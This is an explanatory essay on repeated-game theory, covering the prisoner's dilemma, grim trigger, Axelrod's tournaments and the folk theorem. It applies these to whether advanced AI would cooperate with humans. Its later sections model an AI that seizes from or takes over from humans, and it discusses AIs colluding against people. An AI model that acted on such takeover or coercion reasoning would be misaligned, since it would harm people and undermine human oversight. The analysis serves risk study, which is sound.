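# Repeated games, reputation and the power-parity conditions for cooperation

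## How repetition can make cooperation rational

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. It shows that two people who each look after their own interests can both end up worse off than if they had trusted each other. It also shows that the same two people can have selfish reasons to behave well if they expect to keep meeting. Biologists use these results to explain how cooperation could evolve among competing animals, and economists use them to explain why firms keep promises that no court would enforce. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer from them that advanced AI systems would keep cooperative norms towards one another and towards people, because they would lose more than they gained by breaking those norms. Whether that follows depends on conditions in the mathematics, which a very small example can show.

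### One round

In game theory, a game has players, a set of moves for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. Money often stands in for it, but a payoff can also reflect how much a player cares about other people or a cause.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950. Albert Tucker soon added the story, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each of them leniency for confessing against the other. Staying silent is called cooperation, and confessing is called defection. The payoffs below are a convenient standard example from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), an experiment in which people played the game against an AI chatbot. The first number in each cell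 is Row's payoff, and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Row defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 30 by cooperating and 37 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 17 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in either case, and can see this from its own payoffs without knowing anything about Column's character. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 17 each, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating. A promise to cooperate does not help if nobody can enforce it, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged.

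Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player can raise their payoff from 30 to 37 by defecting.

### A known last round

If the same two players play the prisoner's dilemma twenty times, see each other's move after every round, and know that the twentieth round is the last, the chance to retaliate does not keep them cooperating. The single game they repeat is called the stage game. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, explains this result by starting with the last round. Nothing comes after round twenty, so it is an ordinary one-off prisoner's dilemma and both players defect. Both can foresee this in round nineteen, so cooperating then earns no reward and defecting brings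 no extra punishment, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument is called backward induction. Rasmusen shows that in every Nash equilibrium of the twenty-round game, both players defect in every round.

Real people do not play like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of open length, except in the last few rounds. David Kreps and colleagues offered one explanation in 1982. If a player believes there is some chance that the other will return like for like, rational players can cooperate until close to the end. This explanation is somewhat unsatisfying because the cooperation depends on a gap in what the players know, and players with no doubts about each other's rationality would still both defect.

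The induction works whenever both players know a date by which the game must have ended, even if they do not know exactly when it will end. As that date approaches, the longest the game can still last shrinks towards zero, so the players are in a finite game. Rasmusen distinguishes this case from a game that has the same small chance of ending after every round, where a pair who have already played a thousand rounds can expect as many more as a pair who have played none.

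Cooperation can unravel in a third way, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Becker and Cudd. Suppose there is no final date, but both players know that the chance of another round will one day fall, and stay, so low that later punishment no longer outweighs the gain from defecting. They can then work out when that day will come, and cooperation unravels back from it. The encyclopedia replies that this is a lot to expect of the players. A shopkeeper and a customer would each have to calculate the exact day and be certain that the other had done the same.

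### The discount factor and grim trigger

Backward induction starts from the last round, so it can't be used if another round may always follow. Nash pointed this out almost at once. Flood and Dresher had persuaded two colleagues to play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the two often cooperated. In his comments on a draft of the report, Nash distinguished a game of a hundred rounds from an indefinitely repeated game, which continues after each round with some probability. He also described the strategy now known as grim trigger, and observed that both players using it is an equilibrium of the indefinite game.

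The discount factor, written δ, is used to compare a gain today with losses later. It is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next round's payoff counts against this round's, and it combines patience with the chance of meeting again. If a player values a payoff in the next round at 95 per cent of the same payoff now, and there is an 80 per cent chance of a next round, then δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. A low δ may come from impatience or from a relationship that is likely to end, and both affect the calculation in the same way. The influence of expected later rounds on what a player does now is called the shadow of the future.

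A trigger strategy is a rule of cooperating until the other side defects and then punishing. Grim trigger is the harshest rule of this kind: after a single defection by anyone, defect for ever. Suppose both players follow it, with the payoffs in the table. A player who keeps cooperating gets 30 in every round, and later rounds count for less and less:

30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects gets 37 once. From the next round on the partner defects for good, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well, for 17 a round:

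37 + 17δ + 17δ² + … = 37 + 17δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is worth keeping up when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

30 ≥ 37(1 − δ) + 17δ, that is, 30 ≥ 37 − 20δ

and so δ ≥ 7/20 = 0.35. In general the threshold is the temptation minus the reward for cooperating, divided by the temptation minus the payoff from mutual defection: (37 − 30) / (37 − 17). A player who waits a few rounds before defecting faces the same comparison at that later point, so postponing the breach does not get round it.

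At δ = 0.8, the chance of continuing in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, steady cooperation is worth 150 and a breach 105. At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 37.5 and a breach 41.25, so the agreement collapses in the first round. A defector gains 7 now but loses 13 in every later round, earning 17 instead of 30. Anything that makes the later loss smaller raises the threshold for δ. If a defector could count on 28 a round after the breakdown, the threshold would be 7/9, or about 0.78. If the defector could earn as much as before, no amount of patience would be enough to sustain cooperation.

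With the stage game in the table, grim trigger is also the harshest punishment available, because a player can always secure 17 by defecting. So below 0.35, no scheme of rewards and punishments makes cooperation in every round an equilibrium.

Above it, cooperation is possible and nothing more. Suppose Column intends to defect in every round whatever happens. Row can then cooperate and get 0, or defect and get 17, and neither choice changes anything that Column does later. Defection is Row's best reply in every round, and by the same reasoning constant defection is Column's best reply to Row. Since δ appears nowhere in this argument, mutual defection is an equilibrium for the most patient players imaginable. Anwar and Georgalos make the point about their own game, where δ is far above the threshold: which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. (Mutual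 cooperation and mutual defection are far from the only possibilities, and a family of results known as the folk theorem describes the full range.)

### What makes a threat credible

Grim trigger relies on a threat, and a threat deters only if its target believes it. Suppose a chain store earns 100 a year in a town where it has no competitor, and a rival is considering opening a shop there. If the rival opens and the chain shares the market, each earns 50. If the chain starts a price war, it earns nothing and the rival loses 10. The chain announces that it will fight any newcomer. A rival who believes this does best to stay out, and the chain never has to fight. Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so the threat and the rival's decision to stay out form a Nash equilibrium. But once the rival has opened, the chain earns 50 by sharing and nothing by fighting, so it will share, and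 a rival who foresees this will open the shop.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, drew attention to the problem of credible threats in 1960, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005) credits Reinhard Selten with later formalising his ideas. Selten's test of whether a threat is credible is subgame perfection. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player gains by departing from it in any subgame. The threat of a price war fails this test, because fighting is a bad choice for the chain once the rival has opened its shop. Rasmusen shows that repeating the game in twenty towns does not make the threat credible. The chain will share the market in the last town whatever has happened before, so it has no reputation to protect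 in the nineteenth and will share there too. By backward induction, the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten called this result the chain-store paradox.

Grim trigger passes this test. While nobody has defected, cooperating is the best choice if δ is at least 0.35. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect for ever, so defecting earns 17 and cooperating earns 0. The injured player therefore carries out the punishment out of self-interest, and the offender defects for the same reason. However, two players stuck at 17 would both rather go back to 30, and if they can talk, they may agree to end the punishment. A player who expects this has less to fear from defecting. Anwar and Georgalos note that, with their payoffs and δ, some cooperative equilibria withstand this kind of renegotiation.

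### Tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat is more forgiving than grim trigger, under which a single defection ends cooperation for good. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The player therefore answers each defection with one defection and resumes cooperating after the partner does.

By Selten's test, however, the gentler rule, tit for tat, is the weaker one. Suppose both players use it and one defects once. If the victim retaliates, the two then take turns exploiting each other. At δ = 0.8, this is worth about 103 to the victim, counting from the moment of retaliation, while overlooking the offence and returning to mutual cooperation is worth 150. The victim would rather not punish, so tit for tat relies on the same kind of threat as the chain store's price war.

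Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited academics, and later also readers of computer magazines, to submit programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the one with the highest average score won. Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, the simplest strategy entered, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. Axelrod sent these results to the entrants of the second tournament, and tit for tat won again among 63 entries. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it did well overall because it got almost every opponent to cooperate. Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy should never defect first, should retaliate promptly, should forgive, and should be easy for others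 to understand.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran code of all 63 programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in 63 per cent of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which behaves much like tit for tat but has extra rules for breaking out of cycles of retaliation, won most of the others. With different random numbers, another program could have won the original tournament.

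The setting also favoured reciprocity. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 put the grim-trigger threshold at 0.5, and he told entrants that each match had a 0.00346 probability of ending after any move, which gives a δ of more than 0.996. Every program had the same payoffs as its opponent and the same power to retaliate. Programs in the second tournament cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves on average, and many of their designers had read about the first tournament's result.

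Outside that setting, tit for tat loses its lead. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, average cooperation fell to 65 per cent and Borufsen's entry came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. In a noiseless tournament of 272 strategies, most of the top places went to programs that a learning algorithm had tuned against a large library of opponents. The best of Axelrod's original entries, again Borufsen's, came sixteenth. The leading programs in these larger tournaments still cooperated readily with one another, but they also took advantage of weaker opponents.

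## The argument that advanced agents would keep cooperative norms

Under grim trigger, a patient player, whether kind or ruthless, keeps an agreement because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Some writers think this reasoning could help people live safely alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Researchers usually hope to align such a system by giving it goals that agree with human ones. *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, the opening of a three-part essay on the LessWrong forum, assumes that nobody will be able to control an AGI fully and asks whether humans and a possibly unaligned AGI could still reach a stable equilibrium in which both cooperate.

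### The five premises

Writers seldom state all the premises of this argument together. It needs five:

1. The agents will interact indefinitely.
2. Each agent can see what the others do.
3. Each agent can punish a breach at a price it is willing to pay.
4. Cooperation yields each agent more than force could take.
5. The agents settle on a cooperative equilibrium and not on one of the others.

If all of these hold, a capable agent should keep cooperative norms whatever its final goals.

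The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0 shows why cooperation depends on each of these conditions. If both players know which round is the last, they defect from the start. If Row can defect without Column finding out, Column cannot respond. If Column does find out but cannot retaliate, or would lose too much by retaliating, Row's payoff never drops to 17. If Row is strong enough to make Column keep cooperating while Row defects, Row earns 37 in every round instead of 30, and no discount factor makes it worthwhile to stop. Even when all the other conditions hold, constant mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so something has to lead the players to the cooperative one.

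Punishment is the usual way to make force unprofitable, but a strong player may also leave a weak one alone because the weak one is worth more as a willing partner.

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), a research agenda for the game theory of advanced AI, the computer scientists Conitzer and Oesterheld do not think that repetition solves the problem of cooperation. They point out that some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Cooperation can also be brittle. Conitzer and Moon modelled players on a social network who hear about one another's defections, and found that a gradual change in conditions could suddenly shrink the cooperating group from everyone to no one.

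The claim that the agent's goals don't matter rests on the fact that a payoff can stand for anything, so the same calculation applies to an agent that wants profit and one that wants paperclips. *Morality as Cooperation Part II* adds that the gains from cooperation, such as money, computing power and protection from harm, are useful for most objectives. Different goals tend to require the same means, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. This does not quite justify the phrase "whatever its final goals", because an agent's goals also affect its discount factor. An AI that wants one thing, and can get it this week, has little reason to care about later rounds. An AI that wants its neighbours to suffer loses something by leaving them in peace. The conclusion applies at most to agents with lasting goals that need resources or security.

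### Norms among AIs, norms towards humans, and a change of goals

People who accept the argument may take it to mean that AIs of similar strength would keep cooperative norms towards one another, that AIs would keep them towards humans, or that an AI would come to value them for their own sake. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The case is strongest for AIs of similar strength, because they come closest to power parity, where each side can impose losses on the other that outweigh the gain from a breach. Their cooperation would not necessarily benefit humans. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that when firms set prices by algorithm, cooperation between the algorithms is collusion against the customers. *When the AI Dam Breaks*, a post that favours using rival AIs to defend against a superintelligence, concedes that these AIs might unite against humankind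 instead.

For the argument to cover norms towards humans, its premises have to hold between an AI and humans. (Other AIs might punish a breach on humans' behalf, but that needs a separate argument.) *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) concedes that once AGI surpasses human capabilities, humans can no longer enforce an equilibrium. It also argues that even developers cannot read an AI's preferences, and that the AI has no reason to believe humans are looking after its welfare and no means of dealing with humans who defect. On this account, the conditions for stable cooperation are already missing before any AI becomes the stronger side. Humans may also be slower to reciprocate. Another AI could return a favour in seconds, while a human might take days, and delaying the reward for cooperating has the same effect as lowering the discount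 factor.

Repeated-game theory does not support the idea that an AI would come to value cooperative norms for their own sake. The theory takes payoffs as given, and nothing that happens in the game changes them. A player who keeps an agreement when δ is high and breaks it when δ is low wants the same things in both cases. *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, which discusses ways the theory could fail, compares such an agent to a psychopath who treats friends well until betraying them becomes profitable, and considers it reasonable to expect the same of an AGI trained to cooperate only out of self-interest.

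*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject* therefore relies on the AI forming norms of its own. It draws on Capraro and Perc's hypothesis that people prefer to do what they themselves think is right, whatever the financial consequences. But this hypothesis is about people, and showing that an AI had such a preference would require separate evidence.

Good goals do not guarantee a good equilibrium either. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two AIs each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, which is only as good as its worse half. Each AI's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number. If they tie, they split the bonus. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an AI that drops to 6 gets 10. Each AI has the same incentive to go one lower whenever they tie above 0, and in the only equilibrium both choose 0. With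 a finer scale of qualities, even an arbitrarily small bonus gives the same result.

### Hall, *Morality as Cooperation* and *Gaming the Future*

Hall (2000) makes an early version of the argument in *Ethics for Machines*. Hall, a computer scientist, describes moral codes as rules that evolved because the societies that followed them prospered. He expects machines as intelligent as humans to recognise for themselves that they need such rules, but warns that much more intelligent beings would soon reject a moral theory that was flawed and plainly designed to favour humans. He also thinks that AIs left to evolve a conscience would do so only after many of their societies had died out from infighting, so he wants engineers to build one in.

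In a later talk with the same title, Hall bases the argument on Axelrod's tournaments. When Axelrod let the more successful programs multiply over generations, cooperative populations emerged. Hall says that the most successful program was often slightly nicer than those around it, but that a much nicer one would get "eaten alive" in an early population. He calls this the moral ladder. An AI that understood it could look for other AIs to cooperate with straight away, and could show its good faith by publishing the part of its code that defines what it wants. Hall adds that the more intelligent minds there are around an AI, the likelier they are to discover any cheating, so an AI that plans far ahead has good reason to be honest.

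This argument makes a reasonable case for cooperative norms among AIs. Those norms would protect humans only if humans can catch an AI cheating and respond, as Axelrod's programs always could with one another.

*Morality as Cooperation* starts from assumptions much like the five premises and illustrates them with three agents. One wants paperclips and will kill or subjugate any agent that threatens its power, another wants profit from voluntary trade, and the third wants to preserve biodiversity without violence. The other two would have good reason to eliminate the paperclip maker, which can foresee this and adopt a stricter moral code in time. All three can then pursue their own objectives within common limits. The paper states that a code without enforcement is unstable because free riders will exploit it. The example therefore depends on the other two agents being strong enough together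 to eliminate the paperclip maker.

*Part III* explains why an AGI may have less reason to cooperate than a person does. A handful of people acting together can overpower even the strongest individual. Killing someone also doesn't give the killer that person's productive abilities, which others can usually use only through social means such as employment or intimidation. A country that occupies another, by contrast, gains immediate access to its land, industry and resources. *Part III* suggests that an AGI would be more like a country, with its strength measured in computing power or memory. If so, an AGI would gain more from force than a person does, so cooperation is less likely to be the better option.

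Duettmann's optimism in *Gaming the Future* (2024), the updated version of a book written with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, depends on there being many different AIs. If each is a small part of a large economy, each does better by following rules of voluntary exchange than by fighting all the others. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post replying to the book, compares the idea to the checks and balances of the US Constitution. Duettmann accepts that this arrangement could collapse if one entity grew to nearly the size of the rest of the world. The case for including humans rests on comparative advantage, which means that even someone who is better at everything can gain by specialising and trading with others for the rest. This shows that trading with a weaker partner can be better than ignoring it, but taking the partner's land and energy might be better still.

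### An argument from biology

The most detailed argument from biology is Brennan-Marquez's *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay entered in the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parable of sparrows who plan to find an owl chick and train it as their servant, which hints that things will end badly for the sparrows. Brennan-Marquez accepts that an AGI might be powerful and have goals that conflict with human ones, but thinks it would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. The essay bases this on the claims that species and groups with conflicting goals very often end up in one of these relationships, and that there is no reason to think humans and AGI would be different.

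Ethiopian wolves are one example of cooperation. They wander among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and that the monkeys help them find rodents. The gap in power between humans and bees is much larger. People could probably wipe out bees, but protect them because they pollinate crops. An AGI might keep humans for similar reasons, or in case they became useful one day. Brennan-Marquez concedes that this could amount to domestication, but replies that domestication has not been a catastrophe for Bengal cats.

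In other cases, it is easier to keep out of the way. People who meet jellyfish swim somewhere else. Destroying an opponent tends to get harder as the fight goes on, because the opponent adapts and hits back, and desperate groups can do damage disproportionate to their size. Criminal gangs often divide up territory for this reason. Indifference is the most common relationship. People give no thought to most plankton, for example. But indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species, and Brennan-Marquez admits that an AGI determined to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere might doom humanity without any hostility.

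An AGI would be far more capable than any of these animals, but Brennan-Marquez argues that this alone cannot settle whether it would attack humans, avoid them or cooperate with them, because greater capability makes all three easier. It might make cooperation easier most of all. Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, has argued that people would have work for ants, such as exploring dangerously small spaces, if the two could communicate. An AGI could talk to people, and if it wanted a rare orchid, it might hire them to search instead of building robots.

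Brennan-Marquez is right that the comparison depends on relative cost, but as an AGI becomes more capable, the cost of war may fall faster than the cost of working around humans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working around humans costs an AGI 2 a round and that its discount factor is 0.95. The total is 2 / (1 − 0.95) = 40, so if a war would cost 100, the AGI leaves humans alone. If greater capability halves both costs, to 20 and 50, peace still costs less. If it instead cuts the cost of war to 10, war costs less. War is costly because humans resist, and a sufficiently capable AGI might overcome nearly all resistance. Working around humans is costly because they occupy land and use energy, which do not become less valuable to an AGI as it becomes more capable. Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AGI might find better sources of energy and leave the electricity grid alone, but it might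 want both.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because in many of the peaceful cases the stronger species wanted nothing that the weaker one had. The cases in which it did, as in the rainforest, matter most for humans. Any survey of living species also leaves out those that have already died out. Brennan-Marquez counts a relationship as peaceful enough if neither side wipes out or subjugates the other, a standard that gangs terrorising one another could meet. The essay therefore gives some reason to doubt that an AGI would set out to exterminate people, but little reason to think it would keep a promise to them. Only the part about avoidance depends on retaliation, so only that part resembles a repeated game.

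### Orangutans

Cooperative norms among powerful agents need not extend to weaker ones. Humans cooperate with one another on an enormous scale through trade, laws and treaties, but orangutans have gained very little from it, and people have cleared much of their forest. Orangutans can do some things better than humans, which gives them a comparative advantage, but this has not earned them a place in the human economy.

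The comparison with orangutans challenges the premise that the stronger party gains more from cooperation than from force. Orangutans also cannot punish people, but that alone does not explain their position, because people protect bees, which can do little to punish them. Living bees are worth more to people than anything people could gain by destroying them, whereas the land under the forest is worth more to those who clear it than anything orangutans could give them. Some people do protect orangutans, but mostly because their goals include the orangutans' welfare.

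Brennan-Marquez counts the lack of communication among the main obstacles to cooperation between species, and humans could at least talk to an AGI. If orangutans could talk, they could propose a deal to the people clearing their forest, but they would still need to offer something those people valued more than the land.

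## What the folk theorem guarantees, and the floor it sets for humans

Even if humans had something that a much stronger AI valued, and both sides expected to deal with each other indefinitely, the terms they settled on would matter a great deal, because repetition allows a wide range of equilibria. The folk theorem describes that range. It got its name because game theorists knew the basic version in the 1950s, long before anyone published it. For a weaker party, the theorem is mainly useful for showing the worst and best outcomes they could get in equilibrium.

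### Feasible payoffs, minmax payoffs and patience

The folk theorem is about average payoffs per round. Multiplying a discounted total by (1 − δ) gives an average on the same scale as a single round's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0, mutual cooperation in every round at δ = 0.8 is worth 150 in total, or 30 a round.

A set of average payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces it. Players can mix outcomes by taking turns, or by acting on a coin toss that everyone can see. Two players who take turns exploiting each other in that prisoner's dilemma average about 18.5 each, and no mixture gives them both 35.

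The other limit is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. For player i it is

minmax payoff of i = min (over the others' strategies) of max (over i's strategies) of i's payoff

Player i's minmax payoff is the most i can get when the other players choose first and try to make i's payoff as low as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 17, which a player can always secure by defecting. No equilibrium can give players a lower average than their minmax payoff, because they could do better by playing a best reply in every round.

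The others may also randomise. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that this often lowers the minmax payoff, because a player in a guessing game does worse against an unpredictable opponent. They also mention that two or more opponents can sometimes push a player lower still by secretly coordinating their random choices. They leave this possibility out, as was usual, and *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) likewise has each opponent randomise independently. If humans faced several AIs that could coordinate in private, the usual minmax definition might overstate how well protected humans were.

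*Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) states Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem as follows. For any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minmax payoff, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every discount factor δ between that threshold and 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields exactly those average payoffs. Games with three or more players need an extra condition. Payoffs above the minmax are called individually rational. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) remarks that equilibrium payoffs must obviously be feasible and individually rational, but that, surprisingly, almost nothing else is required.

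The folk theorem allows very unequal outcomes even between players of equal strength. Suppose Column cooperates in every round, while Row defects in two rounds out of five. Row averages 32.8 per round and Column 18. This is an equilibrium outcome if both are patient enough, since Column would get only 17 per round if the arrangement broke down. Column would have to be very patient, because the difference is only 1 per round.

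The standard theorem assumes that all players have the same discount factor, but humans and an AI need not. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, study two players who differ in patience. The more patient player can give up payoffs early in return for more later, which widens the set of feasible average payoffs. But many of these trades cannot be sustained in any equilibrium, however patient the players are. For example, if one generation of humans takes generous terms now and leaves its successors with very little, the successors will have no reason to keep the bargain.

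The theorem can also apply to some encounters that happen only once. Kovarik (2024) considers AI agents that jointly watch a simulation of their situation before acting. The simulation contains further simulations, each with a small chance of failing, so the nesting eventually ends. This is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so the folk theorems still apply, including their bad equilibria. This would not obviously help humans, because nobody can simulate them in this way.

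### Friedman's punishments and Fudenberg and Maskin's

In the simplest proof of a folk theorem, the players threaten to hold anyone who breaks the arrangement to their minmax payoff forever. This gives a Nash equilibrium, but the threat may not be credible, because carrying it out may hurt the punishers more than the offender.

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) uses a milder threat. After a breach, all players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, as with grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player is then making the best reply to the others, so nobody needs a further reason to carry out the punishment. But this method supports only outcomes that every player prefers to the stage-game equilibrium, and in some games the payoffs from that equilibrium are far above the minmax payoffs.

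Fudenberg and Maskin extend the folk theorem down to the minmax payoffs while keeping the threats credible. Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein had already done this for players who do not discount the future. In their equilibria, the others punish an offender for just long enough to cancel the gain. Anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn, as is anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can break down when players discount. In their example, the punisher loses 2 in every round, while the victim gets 0. The punisher will accept this only under threat of a longer punishment, which must be backed by a still longer one. This endless escalation fails because rounds in the distant future count for too little.

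In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds after any breach and then return to the original arrangement. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again. During the punishment a player may earn less than the minmax payoff, because minmaxing the other side can lower the player's own payoff. Doing something else could then bring a gain in that round, but only up to the minmax payoff, and it would delay the return to the original arrangement. Fudenberg and Maskin keep the punishment short enough that patient players prefer to go through with it.

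With three players, there may be no way for all of them to minmax one another at once, and the folk theorem can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players each choose one of two options, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4. Since the players always receive the same payoff, nobody can punish one of them without punishing all three, and at least one player can always expect 1/4 or more by deviating.

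Their remedy is a condition called full dimensionality, which means that the players' payoffs can vary independently enough for each punisher to receive a small reward afterwards. Abreu and colleagues showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that they rank every gamble over the outcomes in the same way. Two copies of an AI system with identical goals, both dealing with humans, would violate this condition. Neither copy could be relied on to punish the other, since it would also be punishing itself.

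### An unequal game

In an example game between humans and an AI, each round humans either produce goods or withhold them, and the AI either trades for what it wants or seizes it. The payoffs are invented, and the human payoff is listed first.

| | AI trades | AI seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans produce** | 4, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **Humans withhold** | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |

If the AI seizes, humans do best to withhold, which gives them 1. If it trades, they can get 4. Seizing is therefore the worst the AI can do to them, and the human minmax payoff is 1. If humans withhold, the AI does best to seize, which gives it 3. If they produce, it can get 8, so its minmax payoff is 3. Seizing is better for the AI whatever humans do, so the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for humans to withhold and the AI to seize. That equilibrium gives both sides their minmax payoffs, so in this game Friedman's punishment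 is as harsh as any.

With the threat of withholding for ever, steady trade can be an equilibrium. The AI gets 6 a round if it keeps trading. If it seizes, it gets 8 once and 3 a round after that. It keeps trading if

6 ≥ 8(1 − δ) + 3δ

that is, if δ is at least 0.4. Humans need no patience at all, since producing beats withholding whenever the AI trades.

The theorem also allows arrangements that are much worse for humans. Suppose humans produce in every round, and the AI trades in a share p of the rounds and seizes in the rest. Humans average 4p and the AI averages 8 − 2p. The theorem requires only that humans average more than 1, so p only has to exceed 1/4. The AI could seize in almost three rounds out of four, leaving humans with slightly more than 1 while it averaged nearly 7.5. Humans would keep producing because they would get only 1 if they stopped.

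The unequal arrangement can even be easier to maintain. Suppose the AI draws lots in each round to decide whether to trade or seize, with equal chances, and humans can check the draw afterwards. The AI averages 7 and humans average 2. When the draw comes up "trade", the AI gets 6 now and an average of 7 in each later round if it obeys, against 8 now and 3 in each later round if it doesn't. It obeys if its discount factor δ is at least 1/3. An AI with a δ of 0.35 would break an agreement to trade in every round but keep one that let it seize half the time, because it gets more from the second agreement and so has more to lose from a breakdown.

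Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019), in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, find the same pattern where the two players have identical payoffs. One player, the leader, promises to answer defection with defection and to answer cooperation with cooperation only some of the time. Their payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.75 for exploiting the other, 0.5 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. If the leader returns cooperation 60 per cent of the time, the follower averages 0.6 and the leader 1.3. The follower cooperates because 0.6 is still better than the 0.5 from mutual defection. The leader would gain only 0.45 from cheating once, compared with 0.75 under equal terms. If the follower punishes the leader by going back to mutual defection, the follower loses 0.1 a round and the leader loses 0.8. They conclude that a follower with limited influence may prefer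 unfair terms because the leader is more likely to keep them.

### Adding a takeover

Now give the AI a third move. If it takes over, humans get −10 and the AI gets t, whatever humans do in that round. (A takeover that ended the game would leave no later rounds in which to reward or punish anyone. Here the AI can take over in one round and go back to trading in the next, so the folk theorem still applies.)

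The human minmax payoff immediately falls from 1 to −10, whatever the value of t. A minmax payoff depends on what the other side can do, regardless of how doing it would affect that side's own payoff. If t is 2, the AI would not take over in a single round, because it earns 3 by seizing from humans who withhold. Every equilibrium under Friedman's punishments would still give humans more than 1, but many under Fudenberg and Maskin's would give them 1 or less.

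For example, suppose humans produce and the AI seizes in every round, giving humans 0 and the AI 8. If humans ever withhold, the AI takes over for one round while they withhold again, and then both go back to producing and seizing. Any departure from the punishment restarts it. Humans who withhold gain 1 now and lose 10 in the next round, so withholding leaves them worse off if δ is above 0.1. During the punishment, the AI gets 2 from taking over when it could have 3. But if it doesn't take over, the punishment restarts and it gets 2 in the next round instead of 8, so the threat is credible if δ is at least 1/6. In this equilibrium, the AI never takes over, but its ability to do so keeps humans at 0, below their previous floor.

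Once t is above 3, it becomes the AI's minmax payoff, because the AI can always secure t for itself and no punishment can push it lower. Steady trade then requires 6 ≥ 8(1 − δ) + tδ, so δ must be at least 2/(8 − t). At t = 6, no δ below 1 is high enough. Every equilibrium must give the AI at least t, and along the line from steady trade to steady seizure, each extra 1 for the AI lowers the human payoff by 2. The human average can therefore be no higher than 16 − 2t once t reaches 6.

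| AI's payoff from taking over (t) | Human minmax payoff | AI's minmax payoff | δ needed for steady trade | Upper limit on the human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such move | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 2 | −10 | 3 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5 | −10 | 5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 6 | −10 | 6 | Not possible | 4, never quite reached |
| 7 | −10 | 7 | Not possible | 2, never quite reached |
| 8 | −10 | 8 | Not possible | 0 |

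The limits at t = 6 and t = 7 are never quite reached because the AI must earn slightly more than t, or it would seize once and take over from then on. With t = 6 and δ = 0.95, humans can get at most about 3.8. At t = 7, the AI has to seize in at least half the rounds. At t = 8, it is indifferent between taking over and seizing from humans who keep producing, and above 8 it takes over in every round whatever humans offer.

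### What sets the floor in practice

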